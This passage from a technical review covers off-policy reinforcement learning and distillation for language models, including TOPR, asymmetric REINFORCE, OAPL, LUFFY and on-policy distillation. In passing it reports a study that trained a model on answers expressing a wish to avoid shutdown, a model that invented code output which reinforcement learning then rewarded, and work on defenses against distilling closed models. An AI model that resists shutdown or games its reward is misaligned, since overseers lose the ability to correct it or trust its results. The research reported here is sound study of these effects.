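
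It may not, because TOPR's treatment of failures assumes that the learner might have written them. In the earlier example of a 1,000-token text from a different model, the weight is around 10⁻²² from the first step. Practically all of that model's failures would then have a negligible effect on training. TOPR would stay stable, but it would reduce to SFT on the other model's successes.

### Where to put the baseline

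Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, change only the baseline in REINFORCE. The advantage is r − V, where r is the attempt's reward and V is a number the developer chooses. The loss is the average of −(r − V) log π(y|x) over the sampler's attempts, with no importance weights. Lowering V shifts the emphasis from penalizing failures to reinforcing successes. They prove that the method improves the policy if V is no higher than the expected reward.

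Off-policy, V affects where the learner ends up. Consider a choice between a few options, where the learner can adjust the logit of each one separately. If r̄ is the sampler's average reward, the push on the logit of option a is:

μ(a) (r(a) − r̄) + (r̄ − V) (μ(a) − π(a))

The first term favours options that beat the average, in proportion to how often the sampler chose them. The second term pulls the learner towards the sampler if V is below r̄ and pushes it away if V is above r̄. This push gets stronger as the learner moves away, and the learner eventually puts all its probability on one option.

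Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025) use a three-option example in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* to show how training on a fixed sampler's data can settle on the wrong option. The first two rows below give the rewards and the sampler's probabilities, so r̄ is 0.58. The learner starts out picking the worst option 90% of the time.

| | Option A | Option B | Option C | Expected reward |
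|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | |
| Sampler | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| Learner before training | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Learner after training, V = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learner after training, V = 0.58 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Learner after training, V = −0.42 | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.73 |

With V = 1, the learner ends up always choosing the worst option, A. The data penalises A, but the push away from the sampler's choices is stronger, and it favours whichever option the learner already chooses most. With V at the average, the second term vanishes and the first stays constant, so the learner shifts towards B until it chooses only B. C has a higher reward, but the sampler seldom chose it. With V well below the average, the learner improves and then settles on a mixture of options. If the developer then collects new attempts from the improved learner and trains again,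 C's share grows by the largest factor each round. With a fixed dataset from another model, the developer can run only the first round.

Le Roux and colleagues' method, TOPR, shrinks the penalty on a failure as the learner becomes less likely to produce it, whereas Arnal and colleagues' asymmetric REINFORCE relies on the baseline to limit the penalty. This difference may explain why Le Roux and colleagues got their best results when failures had most of the weight, while Arnal and colleagues advise favouring successes.

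*Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) reports a test of training on attempts by an older copy of the learner, again with visible reasoning. Asymmetric REINFORCE averaged 48.4% on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 46.4% for GRPO. It did better than GRPO on a set of MATH problems (79.2% versus 70.2%) but worse on two competitions, AIME 2025 (14.2% versus 18.5%) and AMC 2023 (58.8% versus 63.3%).

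### A condition that holds for any author's text

These methods repair a formula that was meant for on-policy data. Yao and colleagues derive an update without assuming anything about who wrote the text. They start from a modest aim, which is to raise the learner's expected reward while keeping it close to its current policy π_now. The objective is the expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new policy from the current one, where β sets how strongly the objective discourages change. The best policy for this objective has a known form:

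π_new(y|x) is proportional to π_now(y|x) × e^{r(y)/β}

With β = 1, the probability of a right answer relative to a wrong one grows by a factor of e, about 2.7. The quantity r(y) − β log[π_new(y|x)/π_now(y|x)] is the same for every text y, whether the learner, another model or a person wrote it.

A developer can therefore take any group of scored texts, compute this quantity for each, and use the squared differences between all the pairs as a loss. At the start of the step the new policy equals the current one, so all the log ratios are zero. Yao and colleagues show that the first gradient step is then proportional to the average over the group of:

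(r(y) − r̄) ∇log π(y|x)

This is group-relative REINFORCE, which is GRPO's update without the importance weights, the clipping and the division by the standard deviation. The same update produced the second outcome in the example, where the learner settled on B, so Yao and colleagues don't claim that it finds the best policy from arbitrary data. Each step enforces the condition only on the texts in the group, and the new learner then becomes the reference, so nothing limits how far the learner can move over many steps. Yao and colleagues recommend limiting the size of updates and choosing the data with care, for example by dropping some low-scoring texts. In their analysis, clipping contributes much more to GRPO's stability than importance weights do, and developers can often widen the clipping range far beyond the usual values.

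OAPL, the method with which Ritter and colleagues trained on copies more than 400 updates old, also enforces this condition, but it keeps the reference fixed for many steps. The reference is the sampler itself, and the loss for each attempt is:

( β log[π(y|x)/μ(y|x)] − (r(y) − V̂) )²

Here V̂ is β times the logarithm of the group's average of e^{r/β}. For the four attempts at 27 + 3 × 6, with rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0 and β set to 1, V̂ is 0.62, so the target for the log ratio is 0.38 for a success and −0.62 for a failure. The learner should therefore write the successes about 1.46 times as often as the sampler did and the failures about 0.54 times as often. Training stops lowering a failure's probability when it reaches that level, and raises it if it has fallen further. This makes repeated passes over old data much safer than with REINFORCE.

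In their mathematics experiments, Ritter and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 with OAPL, refreshing the sampler only every 50 updates. OAPL scored higher on three 2025 competitions than GRPO with importance weights, which used attempts at most one update old. OAPL training also remained stable when they refreshed the sampler every 100 updates. OAPL raised pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, for every k they tried from 1 to 256. This suggests that training did more than make the model more consistent on problems it could already solve.

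The lag of about 400 updates comes from their programming experiment. A 14-billion-parameter model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the researchers discarded prompts on which all eight failed. They trained on the rest without refreshing the sampler, then repeated the process with 4,000 prompts. The match with the published coding model DeepCoder has two caveats. The researchers couldn't reproduce DeepCoder's published score, so they compared against their own lower measurement, and they reported the best of their four saved versions. The sampler was always an earlier version of the learner with its reasoning visible, and because of the filtering, it had solved every training problem at least once.

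In the example, OAPL's targets differ by only 1 between a success and a failure. If the learner starts as a copy of the sampler, the log ratio starts at 0 and the rewards determine all the movement. For the 1,000-token text from a different model, the log ratio starts at −50, so nearly all of the update raises the learner's probability of that text towards the sampler's, whether the text succeeded or failed. A larger β makes this worse because it multiplies the gap. A developer could instead use the learner's own starting policy as the reference, as in Yao and colleagues' derivation. The log ratio would then start at 0 and the sampler's probabilities would not be needed, but the loss would still enforce the condition only on texts that the learner hardly ever writes.

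### The explanation from pessimism

Methods without importance weights work better than their derivations suggest. *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic* (Sakhi, Arzhantsev et al., 2026) attributes this to their losses, which train the model toward a more cautious policy than the one in the derivation. In research on learning from fixed data, pessimism means distrusting high scores based on few examples, because some of those scores are due to luck and a policy that pursues them will do worse than they predict.

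Let ρ be the learner's final probability of a text divided by the sampler's, and A the text's advantage. According to the derivation, the loss leads to ρ = e^{A/β}. But the learner's probabilities must also sum to 1, and this is compatible with the targets only if the baseline is exactly right. In general, Sakhi and colleagues show, training leads to the solution of:

log ρ + λρ = A/β

The value of λ is set so that the probabilities sum to 1, and it depends on the baseline. If λ is 0, the result is the exponential rule from the derivation. A lower baseline makes λ positive, which limits the largest increases. For a text with A/β = 5, the exponential rule multiplies the probability by 148, but with λ = 1 the factor is about 3.7. A baseline that is too high makes λ negative. High-scoring texts then gain more probability than under the exponential rule, and small errors in the advantage can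 have very large effects.

OAPL's baseline V̂ would be exact with unlimited attempts per prompt, but with only a few, it errs in the harmful direction. Ritter and colleagues avoided this problem by using one value of β in the regression and another in V̂. Sakhi and colleagues explain that a larger β in V̂ helps because it lowers V̂ towards the plain average reward, which makes λ positive. They propose using r − r̄ + β as the advantage instead, which guarantees that λ is at least 1.

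They tested this on Qwen3-8B, using attempts by older copies of the learner with their reasoning visible. At a lag of 32 updates, their version stayed stable for β = 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, while OAPL's attempts lost their variety and its reward fell at the small values. Their version also reached higher rewards than OAPL at lags of up to 256 updates. OAPL used a single β in these runs, as in the derivation. The comparison therefore supports the explanation but doesn't show that the new version beats OAPL as Ritter and colleagues ran it.

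Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, reach a similar conclusion by asking which off-policy updates would leave the best policy unchanged if the learner had already found it. Among updates that multiply an advantage by a weight for the whole attempt, they find only two kinds that would. One uses the full importance weight. The other adds a penalty for moving away from a reference policy and uses the average penalised reward as the baseline. Under the best policy, every text then has the same penalised reward, so all the advantages are zero. Without the penalty, an average baseline doesn't have this property.

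They also prove how well the second kind of update can do. With the average as the baseline, the data must cover every policy the learner might become. Lowering the baseline by a constant, as in asymmetric REINFORCE, adds some SFT on everything the sampler wrote. This weakens the requirement, and the learner then comes close to any policy the data covers well. The possible shortfall shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts but grows with a measure of how far that policy is from the sampler.

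This measure is the chi-squared divergence, which equals the variance of the importance weights. Mismatch therefore still limits what the developer can expect, even though the loss no longer contains the weights. When the data comes from a recent copy of the learner, the divergence is small and the guarantee includes policies somewhat better than that copy. Data from a different model covers that model's own policy best, so the guarantee is mainly that the learner will come close to that model, which imitation also offers. The bound is looser the further that model is from the reference policy.

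### Mixing a stronger model's solutions with the learner's own

LUFFY, a method from Yan and colleagues, is the best evidence that a loss can teach a model to do more than imitate another model's data. Each training group contained one solution from DeepSeek-R1 and seven from the learner itself. R1's reasoning was fully visible. Yan and colleagues kept only R1 solutions with a correct answer and at most 8,192 tokens, which left about 45,000 problems.

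The group's average reward determines how strongly the learner imitates R1. Yan and colleagues calculate each solution's advantage by subtracting this average from its reward, without dividing by the standard deviation. If all seven of the learner's attempts fail, the average is 1/8, so R1's solution has an advantage of 0.875 and each failure has −0.125. If four of the seven succeed, R1's advantage drops to 0.375. If all seven succeed, it is zero and the problem has no effect. The learner therefore imitates R1 most on problems it can't solve, and it can compare R1's solution with its own failures on the same problem, which a dataset of R1's solutions doesn't include.

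LUFFY also addresses the problem of shrinking updates. It never multiplies ratios along the text, so longer texts don't shrink the updates, and its reshaped ratio makes updates on unlikely tokens larger. The multiplier on a token's update peaks at 0.25, when the learner gives the token probability 0.1. It is lower for less likely tokens and for more likely ones, so tokens to which the learner already gives high probability have little effect. A token to which the learner gives a one-in-a-million chance still gets a multiplier of only about 0.00001, compared with 1 in SFT. LUFFY therefore teaches the learner steps that are unusual for it, but hardly any that it would almost never take.

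Yan and colleagues isolated the effect of the loss by training another model on the same mixture as LUFFY, seven of the learner's attempts and one R1 solution per problem, but with an ordinary SFT loss on the R1 solution. That model averaged 40.1% on the six mathematics benchmarks, 5.4 points below on-policy training and 10 points below LUFFY. On three tests outside mathematics, LUFFY scored 57.8%, SFT alone 47.5%, and SFT followed by reinforcement learning 44.8%. On-policy training scored 57.3% on those tests, so R1's solutions added little outside mathematics, but LUFFY avoided the drop that SFT caused.

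One drawback is that the update is biased, meaning it no longer estimates the gradient of the learner's expected reward. The constant 0.1 also comes from trial and error. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), which proposes a rival method that conditions the learner on the opening of an off-policy solution, reproduced LUFFY for comparison and also chose 0.1 after trying 0.01 and 0.2. LUFFY doesn't save much of the compute needed to generate attempts either. Training took 616 GPU hours, compared with 192 for SFT and 1,040 for SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

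### Programs without reasoning

In *Efficient Post-training of LLMs for Code Generation With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Anand and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder models on programs written by people, which contained no reasoning. The programs came from CodeNet, a public collection of about 14 million submissions, many of them wrong, to some 4,000 programming problems. The researchers used the Python submissions and scored them by what happened when they ran: +1 for passing every test, −0.1 for failing a test, −0.5 for running out of time, −0.6 for crashing and −1 for not compiling. They trained on groups of four programs for the same problem, with at least one right and one wrong. The update was the advantage times ∇log π, without importance weights.

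| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, one attempt | Before training | SFT | Offline reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory problems | 4.5% | 9.2% | 7.7% |
| Interview problems | 7.0% | 11.3% | 12.1% |
| Competition problems | 1.4% | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| MBPP, a set of simple tasks | 64.4% | 63.2% | 64.0% |

The reinforcement learning figures use GRPO's form of the advantage. Relative to the starting score, the gain over SFT was largest on competition problems. The chance of solving one of these problems at least once in ten attempts rose from 8.2% to 11.5% with reinforcement learning and fell to 6.3% with SFT. SFT was better on easy problems, and neither method helped on MBPP, where the model was already strong. The model seems to have learned something about hard problems from the wrong programs that it did not learn from copying alone. Still, the gain on competition problems is 1.25 percentage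 points from a very low base, and the study has no on-policy run for comparison.

With the 0.5-billion-parameter model, the same method achieved almost nothing on these problems. When Wu and colleagues replaced each advantage with its exponential, the score on interview problems rose from 0.06% to 2.15%, slightly above SFT's 1.87%. They suggest that small models need rewards on a different scale. However, an exponential is always positive, so this version never pushes a program's probability down. It is SFT with more weight on the better programs, and its improvement fits the finding that penalizing another sampler's failures is risky.

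### Which results reach the output-only case

Most of the experiments used information that a closed model's outputs don't include.

| Method | Who wrote the off-policy text | Reasoning in the data | Sampler's probabilities needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPR | the learner's starting copy, and a larger model in one test | complete | for failures |
| Asymmetric REINFORCE, independent test | an older copy | complete | no |
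| OAPL | a copy up to about 400 updates old | complete | for every attempt |
| OAPL with a shifted average | a copy up to 256 updates old | complete | for every attempt |
| LUFFY | a different, stronger model | complete | no, set to 1 |
| Offline training on CodeNet | human programmers | none | no |

The results for older copies of the model being trained don't carry over to outputs from a closed model. A developer can't compute OAPL's loss without μ, the probabilities the closed model gave its outputs. The other methods can still run, but they offer no improvement over SFT if every answer from the closed model is right and earns a reward of 1. In that case, asymmetric REINFORCE multiplies each update by the same positive number, 1 − V, which makes it plain SFT. TOPR is also SFT because there are no failures to weight. Group-relative REINFORCE has advantages of zero, so it doesn't update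 the model. CodeNet avoided this problem because it includes many wrong programs that people submitted.

The CodeNet study comes closest to the output-only case, and it shows that reinforcement learning on finished answers can be useful when some are right and some are wrong. But its models write a program directly after the question, so the lack of reasoning in the data didn't hurt them. The result therefore doesn't apply to a model that reasons first.

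LUFFY compares the stronger model's outputs with the learner's own attempts, so it would still produce a signal when all the stronger model's outputs are right. But if the stronger model gave an answer without reasoning, in a group with seven reasoned attempts by the learner, that answer would have its largest advantage, 0.875, when all seven attempts had failed. The update would then encourage the learner to skip its reasoning on the problems where it most needs to reason.

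## Whether a different model's data is worse than an older copy's

An importance weight depends only on how probable a text is for the learner and for the sampler. A different model's solutions are usually less probable for the learner than an older copy's. If that is the only reason they are worse, a developer could fix the problem by choosing more probable ones. But models also differ in how they split a problem into steps, what they check and how they lay out their work. A learner that picks up another model's habits may reason badly with them, even if the text isn't especially improbable.

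### Training on another model's chat answers

In 2026, researchers tested these explanations by training models on everyday chat answers and measuring skills that the answers didn't teach. The learners included three Qwen3 models of 4 to 235 billion parameters, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.1. The teachers ranged from the small Llama-3.1-8B to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. For each pair, they ran SFT on the teacher's answers to prompts from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary requests, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. They then tested the learner on 200 problems from each of four benchmarks.

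Most scores fell little or not at all on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that the model answers with a single token, and on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions. Some learners did much worse on MATH-500 and a set of olympiad problems, which usually take long reasoning. Scores fell more on the harder MATH-500 problems, and the size of the drop varied widely between pairs of models. Removing the few simple mathematics problems from Alpaca made no difference.

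Imitating weak teachers can't fully explain the decline, since Qwen models also got worse after training on answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. To test whether the mismatch between the learner and the teachers' answers could fully explain it, the researchers measured the answers' perplexity, which is e raised to the average negative log-probability the learner gives each token. (If the learner gives every token a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2.) Perplexity correlated only weakly with how much performance dropped. Training on lists of three-digit numbers from the teacher did much less damage than training on chat answers, although the lists had higher perplexity.

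This is weaker evidence against distance than it seems, because perplexity doesn't measure mismatch. Suppose the teacher and the learner both pick three-digit numbers at random. Each gives every number a probability of about 0.001, so the perplexity is high, but the importance weights are all about 1 and there is no mismatch. A better measure would subtract the teacher's log-probability from the learner's.

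The results of a test on the learners' own text are harder to explain by distance. The researchers instructed each learner to talk like a pirate, then trained it on its answers with the instruction removed. A model would hardly ever write this way without the instruction, so the data should be far off-policy. Yet the learners' scores fell little or not at all, except on IFEval, where pirate speech itself lowers the score.

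The researchers tentatively blame an unfamiliar reasoning style. Qwen models normally set out mathematics with headings and typeset formulas, for example, and they stopped doing so after training on answers from Llama-3.1-8B. Several further results fit this explanation:

- A little SFT on chat answers that the learner had written before the training usually restored most of its performance, though these answers had nothing to do with the benchmarks.
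- Starting the learner's solution with a few words from its original self also helped. The gain came much faster for Qwen models trained on Llama's answers than for Llama models given the same openings.
- When the researchers tied the teacher's answers to one label in the prompt, the learner got worse under that label but not under another. General damage to the weights would have shown up under both.
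- Two Qwen3 models that can reason before answering lost less when the researchers trained them with reasoning switched off and tested them with it switched on.

The last result is relevant to closed models, whose outputs also come without the reasoning. Training on outputs alone seems to preserve much of the learner's own reasoning, but the experiment doesn't show that the learner gained anything from those outputs.

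It is unclear what "style" means here. Pirate speech is also a change of style, so if the explanation is right, the harm must come from something closer to the reasoning than vocabulary is. Distance would also explain the quick recovery, because training the learner on its old answers moves it back towards its old probabilities. Recovery was also incomplete. With up to 64 attempts per olympiad problem, a Qwen model trained on Llama's answers narrowed the gap to the original model but didn't close it. Reinforcement learning with GRPO didn't consistently restore the lost performance, and Llama-3.3-70B remained somewhat impaired after the researchers had trained all its weights.

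### Holding the content fixed

In the chat experiments, the teachers' answers differed in content as well as style. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) kept the content nearly the same in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*. GPT-4.1 first wrote answers that expressed a trait, either concern for animal welfare or a wish to avoid being shut down. Then either GPT-4.1 or the learner, Qwen3.5-4B, rewrote the answers to bring out the reasons for the trait. The learner kept more of its accuracy on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, when it trained on its own rewrites than when it trained on GPT-4.1's. Rewrites by Anthropic's Sonnet 5 also lowered its accuracy, but rewrites by the larger Qwen3.6-27B preserved it about as well as the learner's own.

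de la Fuente and Conmy infer that closeness to the learner's own distribution matters more than the ability of the teacher. That would favour distance, but Qwen3.6-27B belongs to the learner's own family and probably resembles it in both probability and style. The learner's rewrites also had a price, since GPT-4.1's taught both traits more strongly.

A second experiment suggests that recovery can erase some of what a model learned from its teacher. Training Qwen3-32B on Claude Opus's reasoning and answers gave it a new behaviour but lowered its GPQA score. Mixing in Qwen's own answers to unrelated prompts from the start recovered most of the lost score and kept the behaviour, while Sonnet's answers to the same prompts didn't restore the score. When Qwen trained on its own answers only after the other training, the score recovered but the behaviour faded. The quick recoveries in the chat experiments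 may therefore have undone some of what the models had learned as well as the harm.

Another kind of distance is how far training moves the learner from where it started. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal find in *RL's Razor* that this distance, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained and original models on the new task, determines how much a model forgets. On-policy reinforcement learning tends to find the solutions that require the least movement, whereas SFT can end up arbitrarily far from the original model. The pirate result doesn't fit this account well either, because a model that now talks like a pirate has presumably moved a long way on chat prompts.

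Training settings also matter. Lin, Wang and colleagues greatly reduced the side effects of SFT on specialised data by lowering the learning rate (*SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, 2026). If text from different sources is compared at a single learning rate, the effect of an overly large update could look like an effect of the text.

SFT can make a model worse even when the model wrote the training text itself. Thinking Machines had Qwen3-32B answer a set of chat prompts and then trained it on its own unmodified answers. Its ability to follow instructions declined at every practical learning rate. The expected update is zero at first, because the data comes from the learner's own distribution, but any finite batch will contain some answers too often by chance. If the learner gives two answers equally often, a batch of eight may contain six of one and two of the other, and the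 update will make the more frequent answer more likely. Once an update changes the learner, the rest of the dataset comes from an older copy, and Thinking Machines suggest that errors then accumulate as they do with any off-policy data. A fair test of another model's text therefore has to compare it with the learner's own text in the same training procedure, as well as with no training.

### Using the teacher to score the learner's text

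On-policy distillation avoids this drift because the learner generates new text throughout training and the teacher only scores it. At each token, the advantage is:

A_t = log π_teacher(y_t|x, y_<t) − log π(y_t|x, y_<t)

Here y_<t is everything the learner has written so far. Suppose the learner starts solving 27 + 3 × 6 by adding 27 and 3. It gives this step a probability of 0.6, while the teacher gives it 0.01. If the step is a single token, its advantage is log(0.01/0.6), or about −4.1. The learner then multiplies 30 by 6 and writes 180. Given the text so far, both models assign 180 a probability near 1, so the wrong answer gets an advantage near zero. The penalty falls on the step that caused the error, whereas GRPO would give every token of the attempt the same negative advantage.

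The penalty, averaged over the learner's text, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the learner from the teacher. It is called the reverse divergence because SFT reduces the divergence in the other direction, which averages over the teacher's text. The teacher has to respond to situations the learner reaches, as the expert does in DAgger. Training requires neither an answer key nor a finished attempt.

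Thinking Machines applied this to the Qwen3-8B-Base model that they had trained with SFT. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised its AIME 2024 score from 60% to 70%. By their estimate, this took between a ninth and a thirtieth of the computation needed to reach 70% with more SFT, depending on whether one counts the cost of generating the teacher's solutions. They were following an earlier result by the Qwen team:

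| Training of Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on teacher text | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
| then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

The hours don't include training the teacher. In a more controlled test, Thinking Machines trained a model with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used it to teach its own starting version, which caught up in fewer than ten steps. The teacher had already found a good strategy, so the starting version didn't have to search for one.

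The method requires the teacher's probability for every token the learner writes, so it can't use a closed model that returns only its own answers. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) describes a variant without a separate teacher, in which the learner scores its own attempts with the help of a demonstration. The variant depends on how well the learner can use an example in its prompt. The learner forgot less than it did with off-policy training, but it was difficult to get a model that doesn't reason to write out its reasoning.

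Mismatch between models also matters in on-policy distillation. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with two 4-billion-parameter teachers that had similar scores. One was Qwen3-4B in its non-reasoning mode, and the other was the 4-billion-parameter base model after GRPO. The GRPO teacher's most probable next tokens initially overlapped more with those of the learner. It did consistently better with that teacher, and the difference remained after the learner's overlap with the two teachers had become about the same.

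An older copy can also be a bad teacher. Li and colleagues took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had improved through reinforcement learning and trained it further, using its earlier version to score its text. The model's performance fell back almost exactly to its old level. A 7-billion-parameter teacher from the same family lowered it to the same level, even though that teacher scored slightly higher than the learner. Without a reward for right answers, the learner moves towards the teacher's behaviour whether or not that behaviour is better than its own.

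Other studies also found that a teacher's test scores are a poor guide to how well it teaches. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the highest-scoring of several Qwen3 teachers was the least effective. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) reports runs that stalled while the learner was still far from the teacher, and it guarantees recovery only for teachers close enough to the learner's starting point. Li and colleagues got some failing runs to work by first training the learner with SFT on the teacher's own text, which increased the overlap.

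### SFT, reinforcement learning or both

In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) tested that kind of preparation with ordinary reinforcement learning. They trained base models on the same mathematics questions in up to three ways: SFT on a teacher's solutions (which they call distillation), GRPO on the learner's own attempts, and SFT followed by GRPO. The teacher was usually Qwen2.5-14B after reinforcement learning, with its reasoning visible, but the smallest learner's teacher was a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained the same way. The table gives average accuracy on GSM8K, Minerva Math and MATH-500.

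| Learner | Before training | SFT | Reinforcement learning | SFT, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.3% | 35.8% | 40.3% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.5% | 61.1% | 64.6% | 65.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5% | 71.6% | 72.6% | 73.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.0% | 80.1% | 82.2% | not run |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.2% | 84.7% | 79.3% | not run |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.2% | 19.8% | 24.3% | 30.5% |
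| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.1% | 36.6% | 64.7% | not run |
| Gemma 2B | 10.6% | 13.5% | 14.7% | 21.5% |

Reinforcement learning beat SFT for seven of the eight models, and combining the two worked best wherever it was tried. The comparison doesn't equalise compute, since SFT used one solution per question and GRPO needs a group of attempts. But extra solutions or extra passes over the data didn't help SFT on the smallest model, and keeping only correct solutions added at most about one percentage point.

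Adding SFT before reinforcement learning improved the Qwen learners' scores by only 0.5 to 1.3 points over reinforcement learning alone, which could be chance. Llama-3.2-3B gained 6.2 points and Gemma 6.8, so the teacher's text was evidently useful to them even though it came from a different model family. However, Llama and Gemma also started out much weaker at mathematics, so they had more to learn from any competent teacher.

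The exception, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, also complicates the explanation based on style, because the teacher's way of reasoning was better for this model than its own. The model tended to write Python code and then invent the code's output. It often got the right answer this way, so reinforcement learning strengthened the habit. The teacher's solutions contained no code like this, and SFT on them removed the habit.

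The choice of teacher could matter more than the choice of method. Qwen2.5-7B reached 80.4% with its own reinforcement-trained version as the teacher, slightly more than with the 14-billion-parameter teacher. It reached 76.1% with a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, but only 54.4% with Qwen3-14B, well below the 70.0% it scored before training. Nearly all of that loss was on the two harder tests. The loss resembles the damage in the chat experiments, but it may have a different cause. The tests cut answers off at 2,048 tokens, and Qwen3-14B can write much longer reasoning than that, so a learner that copied it may have been cut off before finishing its answers.

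### What many attempts reveal

Javaheri and colleagues also measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, by sampling 256 answers to each question from three of the learners. Reinforcement learning raised single-attempt accuracy more than SFT did, but SFT raised pass@k more when k was large (up to 128). SFT followed by reinforcement learning had the best single-attempt accuracy, and sometimes a higher pass@k as well. *Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary* reaches the same conclusion about the two methods.

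Both can be true. In an invented example with two problems, the learner solves the first in 30% of attempts and the second in 0.01%.

| | First problem | Second problem | Average pass@1 | Average pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 0.01% | 15% | 50% |
| After reinforcement learning | 95% | 0.01% | 48% | 50% |
| After SFT on a teacher's solutions | 60% | 5% | 33% | 99.7% |

Before training, fewer than one in a thousand GRPO groups of eight attempts at the second problem contain a success, and a group without one gives the learner no training signal. After SFT on the teacher's text, about a third of the groups contain a success, and reinforcement learning on the learner's own attempts can then make the solution reliable.

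Javaheri and colleagues explain the pass@k results, in an account they call speculative, by the two directions of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. SFT penalises the learner heavily for giving a very low probability to anything the teacher writes, so the learner has to spread its probability over all the teacher's approaches, including some wrong answers in between. They show that reinforcement learning with a bonus for variety is equivalent to minimising the reverse divergence from an ideal teacher that favours all correct answers equally. The learner can do well on this measure by using one reliable approach and ignoring the rest.

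Reinforcement learning with OAPL raised pass@k even for large k, so failure to raise it is not a general rule. A high pass@k can also include lucky guesses, because the checker tests only the final answer. The experiments by Javaheri and colleagues cover only small models and mathematics.

### Preparing for reinforcement learning

Another model's text may therefore be more useful as preparation for reinforcement learning than as the data for it. If a developer reinforces the text directly, the other model determines which attempts the learner can compare, and the mismatch affects every update. Text used only for preparation has to teach the learner enough that some of its own attempts succeed. The attempts in reinforcement learning are then on-policy, so their importance weights are close to 1, and their rewards can correct bad habits that the learner picked up from the other model.

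The preparatory text may not have to be correct. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026), SFT on solutions with deliberate errors lowered accuracy, and it fell further as the share of corrupted solutions grew. Whatever that share was, GRPO then brought the models back to nearly the level of those prepared with correct solutions. Models prepared with "form-only" examples, which taught the shape of a solution, did better than models trained with SFT on correct solutions or with GRPO alone.

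Preparation still has to leave the learner able to succeed sometimes. GRPO's uneven results in the chat experiments show that later training doesn't always repair damage from preparation. It's also unclear whether preparation and reinforcement learning should be separate stages, since LUFFY, which combines them, did better than SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

None of these experiments varied distance and style independently. One that did could take a set of correct solutions and prepare four versions of each, all of similar length:

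| | Probable for the learner | Improbable for the learner |
|---|---|---|
| Learner's own steps and checks | its ordinary solution, or an older copy's | its solution in unusual wording |
| Another model's steps and checks | the other model's solution, reworded by the learner | the other model's solution as written |

The developer would train the same learner on each version at several learning rates and measure how far each run moved the learner from its starting point. The probabilities would have to match within each column, so the developer might have to discard many solutions. If distance explains the loss, results will differ between columns but not between rows. If reasoning style explains it, results will differ between rows even where the probabilities match. To see whether either kind of loss lasts, the developer would then give each trained model the same amount of on-policy reinforcement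 learning and compare pass@1 and pass@k before and after.

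## Whether hidden reasoning traces carry more than outputs and summaries

Most of the teacher models in these experiments showed their reasoning, whereas closed models give only an answer and perhaps a summary of their reasoning. OpenAI has evidence that the learner loses something without the full reasoning, but several academic groups have found that training on traces another model reconstructed from the output can sometimes work about as well as training on real ones.

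### What an answer leaves out

Suppose a developer asks a teacher for the factors of 8,051. In its trace, the teacher tries dividing by 3, 7, 11 and 13, without success. It then rewrites 8,051 as 8,100 − 49, which is 90² − 7², or (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), and multiplies 83 by 97 to check. The output is "8,051 = 83 × 97", and a summary might add that the teacher used a difference of squares.

SFT on the answer alone trains the learner to name the factors straight after the question, which works only for numbers it can memorise. The summary adds the method, but only the trace shows the teacher giving up on division after four tries, looking for another approach and checking the result. The learner will have to make similar decisions on other numbers, including those where a difference of squares doesn't help.

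Reasoning traces may ease the problem of compounding errors because they include some of the teacher's mistakes and how it recovered from them, which a finished answer leaves out.

Some outputs, however, such as worked solutions and full proofs, contain every step of the argument, so the trace adds only the search that led to them. A model that can already search for solutions and check them may not need demonstrations of either skill.

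A model can't fully rebuild a reasoning trace from the answer and summary, because some steps, such as false starts, may leave no sign in either. To write a plausible trace, it has to fill in those steps from its own knowledge, so the usefulness of a rebuilt trace depends on the model that writes it as well as on the teacher's output.

### OpenAI's comparison

The main evidence for the value of traces comes from an internal study in OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026. OpenAI tested how much more cybersecurity skill a student model gains if it sees a teacher's exact reasoning. All the training runs started from the same pretrained student. In the baseline, the student trained on the final responses, reasoning summaries and tool interactions that users normally see, while in the comparison it had the exact traces. The teacher's work consisted of programming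 and defensive cybersecurity tasks, according to the Spanish newspaper report *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (OKdiario, 2026).

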